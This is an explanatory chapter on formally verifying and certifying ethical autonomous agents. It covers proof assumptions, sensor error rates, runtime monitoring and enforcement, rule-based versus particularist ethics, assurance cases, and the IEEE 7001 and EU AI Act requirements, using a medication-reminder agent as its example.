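A proof about an agent holds only under certain conditions, and no toolkit can establish all of them. The medication reminder from the previous section phones a nurse whenever it believes that the user has missed a critical dose. To conclude that it phones after every critical dose the user really misses, the developer needs four more things to be true:

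- E: the model of the environment includes everything that can happen in the home.
- R: the agent reads its terms correctly, so it believes `critical_dose_missed` exactly when the user has missed such a dose.
- D: the program on the device is the one the developer checked.
- S: the checking tools are sound, meaning that they never prove anything false.

The guarantee therefore has the form (E ∧ R ∧ D ∧ S) → φ, where φ is the property. If one of the conditions fails, φ may still hold, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so. If an agent violates a property that its developer had proved, at least one of the four conditions was false, so accident investigators can check those four.

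### How the conditions fail

Developers leave things out of environment models, sometimes on purpose, to keep the search small. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) describes how to check teams of people and drones with MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. The paper's models assume that a drone always eventually flies towards its task. This assumption removes unrealistic runs from the search, but it also removes the case of a drone with a jammed motor.

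A monitor can often check an assumption that the developer has written down, as in the cruise-control example by Ferrando and colleagues, but not one that the developer never noticed making. The best evidence against hidden assumptions is a record of real use that someone has checked for events the model rules out. Even a long record without such events supports the model only for similar homes and users.

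The program on the device may differ from the checked one because someone translated it by hand, updated it later or left out a feature, such as the time limits missing from SLEEC@run.time's humanoid robot. Running the checker on the program itself, as AJPF does, avoids the translation. The developer can also store a digital fingerprint of the checked files and have the device check its own files against it at every start. A fingerprint doesn't work for an agent that learns new rules, because its files keep changing. Such an agent needs checks at run time, which can miss a breach that begins and ends between two checks.

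Checking tools are programs, so they have bugs. Two tools may also give the same rule different meanings, as happens with SLEEC's "unless" clauses. A developer can check the most important properties with two independent tools, and plant known faults in the agent to see whether the checker finds them. Isabelle, the proof assistant behind LogiKEy, reduces the risk by checking every proof step with a small core program, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle should not be able to produce a false theorem.

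### A perfect rule engine with an imperfect detector

Perception is harder to secure, because checking the rules or the program can't reveal that a sensor is wrong. Suppose the reminder's rule engine never makes a mistake, but its pill-box sensor fails to register 5% of missed critical doses, for example because the user opened the box and took nothing out. Out of 1,000 missed critical doses, the agent will phone the nurse about roughly 950 and fail to call about the other 50 or so.

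The proved formula still holds in all 1,000 cases, because in those 50 the agent never believes that the user has missed a dose.

More generally, let *d* be the share of events that the detector misses and *r* the share of detected events that the rule engine mishandles. The share of events without the right response is

1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*).

With *d* = 5% and *r* = 1%, about 60 doses in 1,000 get no call. A perfect rule engine would reduce this to 50, while halving the detector's misses would reduce it to 35. A developer with limited time should therefore improve the detector first.

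A second sensor, such as a scale that weighs the pills, can help a great deal if the two fail independently. If each misses 5% of doses, both will miss the same dose an average of 2.5 times in 1,000. But if 20 of the first sensor's 50 misses happen because the home's power is off, the scale will miss those 20 as well.

Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose users are due to take 100,000 critical doses and miss 1,000. If the sensor detects 95% of the missed doses but also reports 2% of the taken doses as missed, the nurse gets 950 justified calls and 1,980 unnecessary ones. After a few weeks, the nurse may stop answering promptly, even though the agent has followed its rules every time.

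The developer has to test the sensor on real or realistic cases to support a claim about it. A standard rule of thumb is that *n* independent trials without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of "under 1%", the sensor therefore has to detect every one of about 300 missed doses, and for "under one in a thousand", every one of about 3,000. By the same rule, the 750 faultless tests of SLEEC@run.time support a claim of a failure rate below 0.4% for conditions chosen in the same random way. Those tests bypassed the robot's sensors, so they provide little evidence about perception.

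### What a monitor can confirm or refute

A monitor has to reach its verdict from a finite log, although the run may continue indefinitely. According to *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), it can confirm a property only if, given the log so far, the property holds however the run continues, and can refute it only if the property fails however the run continues. Some early definitions of monitorability counted only the detection of violations, according to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), while later ones also count confirmations.

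No finite log can show that an agent has violated a duty to alert the nurse eventually after a fall, because the alert could still come later. The same is true of the travelling agent's goal of getting home. If the rule instead sets a five-minute deadline and the user falls at 10:00, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the log reaches 10:05 without an alert.

The monitor also needs its own clock. If it receives only the agent's events and the agent crashes at 10:01, the log stops there, with no record that the 10:05 deadline has passed.

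A rule that must always hold is harder to confirm than a rule for a single occasion. An agent can obey "alert the nurse within five minutes of any fall" for years and still break it tomorrow. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) makes the general point that a monitor can detect violations of "always" properties but can never confirm that they are satisfied. A monitor can neither confirm nor refute a requirement to keep doing something forever, such as checking the pill box, because after any finite log the agent might stop checking or start again.

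Because final verdicts are often unavailable, some monitors give provisional ones. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) uses verdicts such as "true so far, but could become false". To give such a verdict, the monitor has to work out whether any possible future would reverse it. The paper proves that no procedure can always do this for properties that do arithmetic on changing values, for example by comparing a patient's glucose with the previous reading. It also studies restricted kinds of property for which this can be done.

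Monitoring can also be useful for only part of a run. Suppose the agent must ask for consent on the first day and then keep checking the pill box for ever. If it doesn't ask, the monitor can report a violation at the end of that day, but if it does, no later log can show whether the agent meets the whole requirement. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) points to a weaker notion of monitorability for properties that fail the usual tests but are still worth monitoring.

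Some ethical requirements can't be judged from a single run. A log records only what the agent did, so it can't show whether the agent could always still have reached a nurse. A model checker can check this by exploring the alternatives. Equal treatment requires a comparison between runs, because two patients with the same readings should get the same response, whatever their nationality. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty, and *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) has the monitor examine a set of logs instead of one. Two logs that match except for the patients' nationality and the agent's response would refute equal treatment, but no finite set of logs could confirm it.

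### What an enforcer can impose

An enforcer has to prevent a violation, which is harder than reporting one. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed enforcers that halt a program just before it would break a rule. He modelled them as security automata, which consist of states and the actions allowed in each. For the travelling agent's ticket rule, the automaton starts in a "no ticket" state that lets the agent buy a ticket but not board. Buying a ticket moves the automaton to a "ticket" state that allows boarding. If the agent tries to board without a ticket, the automaton halts it.

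Schneider showed that enforcers of this kind can impose only safety properties, the ones that a run breaks at a definite moment. They can't impose all of these. For example, a requirement to phone the nurse within five minutes is a safety property, but halting the agent doesn't keep the deadline from passing without a call.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later described edit automata, which can also suppress an action and let the agent continue, or insert an action of their own. Suppose a hospital requires a record for every drug drawer its agent opens. An edit automaton can hold back the command to open the drawer until the agent has written the record. It can also enforce some duties to act by carrying out the required action itself.

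| Property | Monitor can confirm | Monitor can refute | Halting can impose | Editing can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never message the carer while privacy is on | no | yes | yes | yes |
| phone the nurse at some point after this fall | yes | no | no | yes |
| phone the nurse within five minutes of this fall | yes | yes | no | yes |
| nurse answers within five minutes of this fall | yes | yes | no | no |
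| keep checking the pill box for ever | no | no | no | yes |

The last column assumes that the enforcer has its own access to the phone and the pill box. Even with that access, it can call the nurse but can't ensure that the nurse answers. Holding an action back works better for software commands than for physical movements, because a robot that has to catch a falling patient can't wait for a record.

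### Obeying the rules and acting well

Even a perfect enforcer only makes an agent follow the rules it has. Under rule S5, the agent would send a meal reminder to every waking patient at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the smart home's fire property could hold even if everyone stayed inside. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) set a higher standard in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, where they call a system reliable to the extent that it makes good decisions in all situations. Making a good decision often means following a rule, such as stopping at a red light, but in rare cases it means overriding one, for example by driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They leave it to others to say what makes a decision good.

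A developer could write the exception into the rule: stay on your side of the road unless crossing over avoids a crash. But there may be a cyclist in the other lane, so the exception needs its own exception. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that the exceptions never end, because a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation can count against it in another. A patient's request to be left alone is normally a reason to leave, but it may be a reason to stay if low blood sugar has made the patient confused. On this view, called moral particularism, good judgement means seeing what matters in the case at hand, and no finite list of rules can replace it.

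Applying a rule also takes judgement. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. A second rule could define "vehicle", but somebody would then have to interpret the definition.

Defenders of explicit rules can accept much of this and still reply that people can inspect, dispute and correct a written rule. A nurse who reads S5 can point to the clause that fails a waking patient, and the developer can change that clause and check the result. An unexplained judgement might be better in a hard case, but critics have less to examine and can't tell from it what the agent will do next time.

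The reply has limits. A correction often comes only after someone has suffered harm, and only if the people affected can find out what the rule was and have it changed. Developers also hope to send exceptional cases to a human, but the agent first needs a rule for recognising them.

Particularism is therefore a strong objection to the claim that an agent acts ethically, but a much weaker one to the claim that it follows certain published rules under stated conditions. The toolkits can support only the second claim, and people can still argue about whether the rules are good enough.

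Written reasons also help explain why an agent broke a rule. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has stored the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it has concluded that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The two cars behave identically, but a BDI agent's log can show which reason applied. The first car needs better data, while the second raises a question of ethics and law whose answer may vary by country. When Fisher and colleagues wrote, German law did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in life-threatening situations, on the grounds that nobody may endanger one person to save another.

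### Agents built by other people

In an open multi-agent system, a developer can prove things only about her own agent. Suppose a hospital's agent and a pharmacy's agent both remind the same user to take a painkiller, and the safe maximum is four doses a day. Each developer proves that her agent never prompts for more than four doses a day. Both proofs are correct, but a user who follows both agents' prompts could take eight doses a day.

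The hospital's developer has three ways to deal with agents she doesn't control. The first is to assume nothing about them and have the model checker try every message they might send at any time. What she proves then holds whichever agents join the system, but she can prove less. For example, she can't prove that a warning reaches the nurse if it has to pass through another company's agent that might discard it.

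She can instead assume that the other agents follow an agreed protocol, which lets her prove more. A monitor can report when an agent breaks the protocol, but by then her guarantee no longer holds, so her agent needs a fallback, such as phoning the nurse directly.

Or she can put the limit on a device the agents share. For example, a pill dispenser that releases at most four doses a day protects the user no matter how many agents send reminders. This works only if somebody controls the dispenser and the user has no other supply of the pills.

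The MCMAS study of drone teams avoids most of these difficulties because its collectives are closed. Its larger model has a fixed set of 11 agents, including the human commanders, and every agent can observe every other agent's actions. That may suit a rescue service that runs the whole operation, but not a system to which strangers can add agents while it is running.

### From results to an assurance case

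Someone outside the development team usually has to decide whether all this evidence is enough. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with the relevant regulations, and they stress that this is a legal rather than a scientific assessment. In 2020 they found that most standards covered autonomy barely or not at all, and that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that checking tools could use. SLEEC's rule editors have since made part of that translation easier, although experts still have to write the rules.

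Their framework divides an autonomous system into three layers, so that regulators can ask for different evidence about each. The lowest layer handles immediate reactions, the middle one applies explicit rules, and the top one uses general principles when no rule applies or the rules conflict. In a rescue robot, the lowest layer might stop the robot on contact, the middle one might keep it to a speed limit near people, and the top one might decide whether to save someone by disobeying an order. Engineers already have methods for testing reactions, and model checkers suit explicit rules. The principles are the hardest to certify, because a regulator first has to say which ones a robot should follow.

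Safety engineers present such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended setting. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) extends the idea to ethics with a template called PRAISE. It builds on four principles: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and respect for human autonomy. Transparency has a supporting role. The paper applies the template to an imagined robo-taxi service in a city centre. For the medication reminder, an argument based on the same principles could include these claims:

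| Principle | Claim | Evidence needed | Can the toolkits supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | users miss fewer doses than before | trial with patients | no |
| Non-maleficence | agent phones the nurse about missed critical doses | proof, tests and the sensor's miss rate | all but the miss rate |
| Autonomy | agent respects the privacy setting, and users understand it | proof and interviews | proof only |
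| Justice | sensor works equally well for users with shaky hands | miss rates for each group | no |
| Transparency | investigators can trace each call to a rule | logs | yes |

The toolkits provide no support for two of the five claims. A regulator could accept every proof and still reject the case because nobody had tested the sensor on people with shaky hands.

The MCMAS method produces evidence for one part of such a case, the agent's decisions in dilemmas. The engineer models the people and drones and checks the model against properties written in temporal logic. The engineer can also study any counterexamples and step through a simulation to see which actions the model permits and why.

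One of its examples is a drone above a packed football stadium with a few seconds of battery left. It can crash into the stadium, or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft. The method has a utilitarian test like HERA's, which permits the action with the highest utility *u*, and a do-no-harm test, which permits any action with *u* ≥ 0.

If the engineer sets *u* to −50 for the stadium and −10 for the aircraft, the utilitarian test permits only the climb. The do-no-harm test permits neither action, but the drone will still come down somewhere. MCMAS can confirm that the model produces these results. A certifier would still have to ask how the engineer chose −50 and −10, and what the drone does when no action is permissible. The paper suggests that engineers consult codes of conduct or safety regulations when they set utilities.

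The certifier would also need evidence that the real drones match the model, because MCMAS checks a model written in its own language, not the software that runs on the drones. The paper presents its method as a step towards certification and does not report any regulator's decision based on it.

### What IEEE 7001 and the EU AI Act require

IEEE 7001 is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, and IEEE (2022) lists it as active. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The standard sets out five levels of transparency for each group of people who need explanations, from minimally acceptable to stringent. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, users need a simple way to understand what a system is doing and why, while accident investigators need to trace its internal processes. The reminder could tell its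 user, "I phoned the nurse because you missed your heart tablet." An investigator would want the times, sensor readings, beliefs and rule behind the call. Logic-based agents can supply both explanations from the same log. However, a system can explain a decision clearly and still have followed a bad rule.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it may not cover every logic-based agent. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include systems that draw conclusions from facts and rules encoded by experts, but exclude those that only carry out operations automatically under rules defined solely by people. A BDI agent that infers new beliefs and chooses between plans probably falls under the Act, while a simple enforcer with a fixed table of "when … then" rules may not. The guidelines are not binding, and they call for each system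 to be assessed separately.

The Act's strictest general requirements concern high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, has postponed them, partly because technical standards were late.

| High-risk system | Source of the requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|
| uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that sorts job applications | AI Act | from 2 December 2027 |
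| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside assessment | AI Act | from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, which could include some robots | new rules under the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |

The medication reminder could fall into the second row if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The 2026 regulation also narrows "safety component" to exclude functions that only assist users or add convenience. A component that phones a nurse about critical doses is more likely to count as a safety component than one that only announces the time.

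Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the main obligations, including risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. None of them requires formal proof, but a developer could put proofs and counterexamples in the documentation and use the agent's logs for record-keeping.

Proofs can't replace measurements, though. Under Article 9, as given by activeMind.legal, developers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. A developer whose sensor misses 5% of critical doses would therefore have to measure and disclose that figure, even if the rule engine were flawless. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with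 people and other systems, which is directly relevant to agents in open systems.

Developers could show compliance more easily with harmonised standards, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a system built to them meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared so far. The others are still in development.

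A high-risk system already on the market when its requirements take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A developer who later edits an agent's ethical rules will have to decide whether the edit is a significant change. If it is, the whole system, including its unchanged parts, has to meet the requirements.
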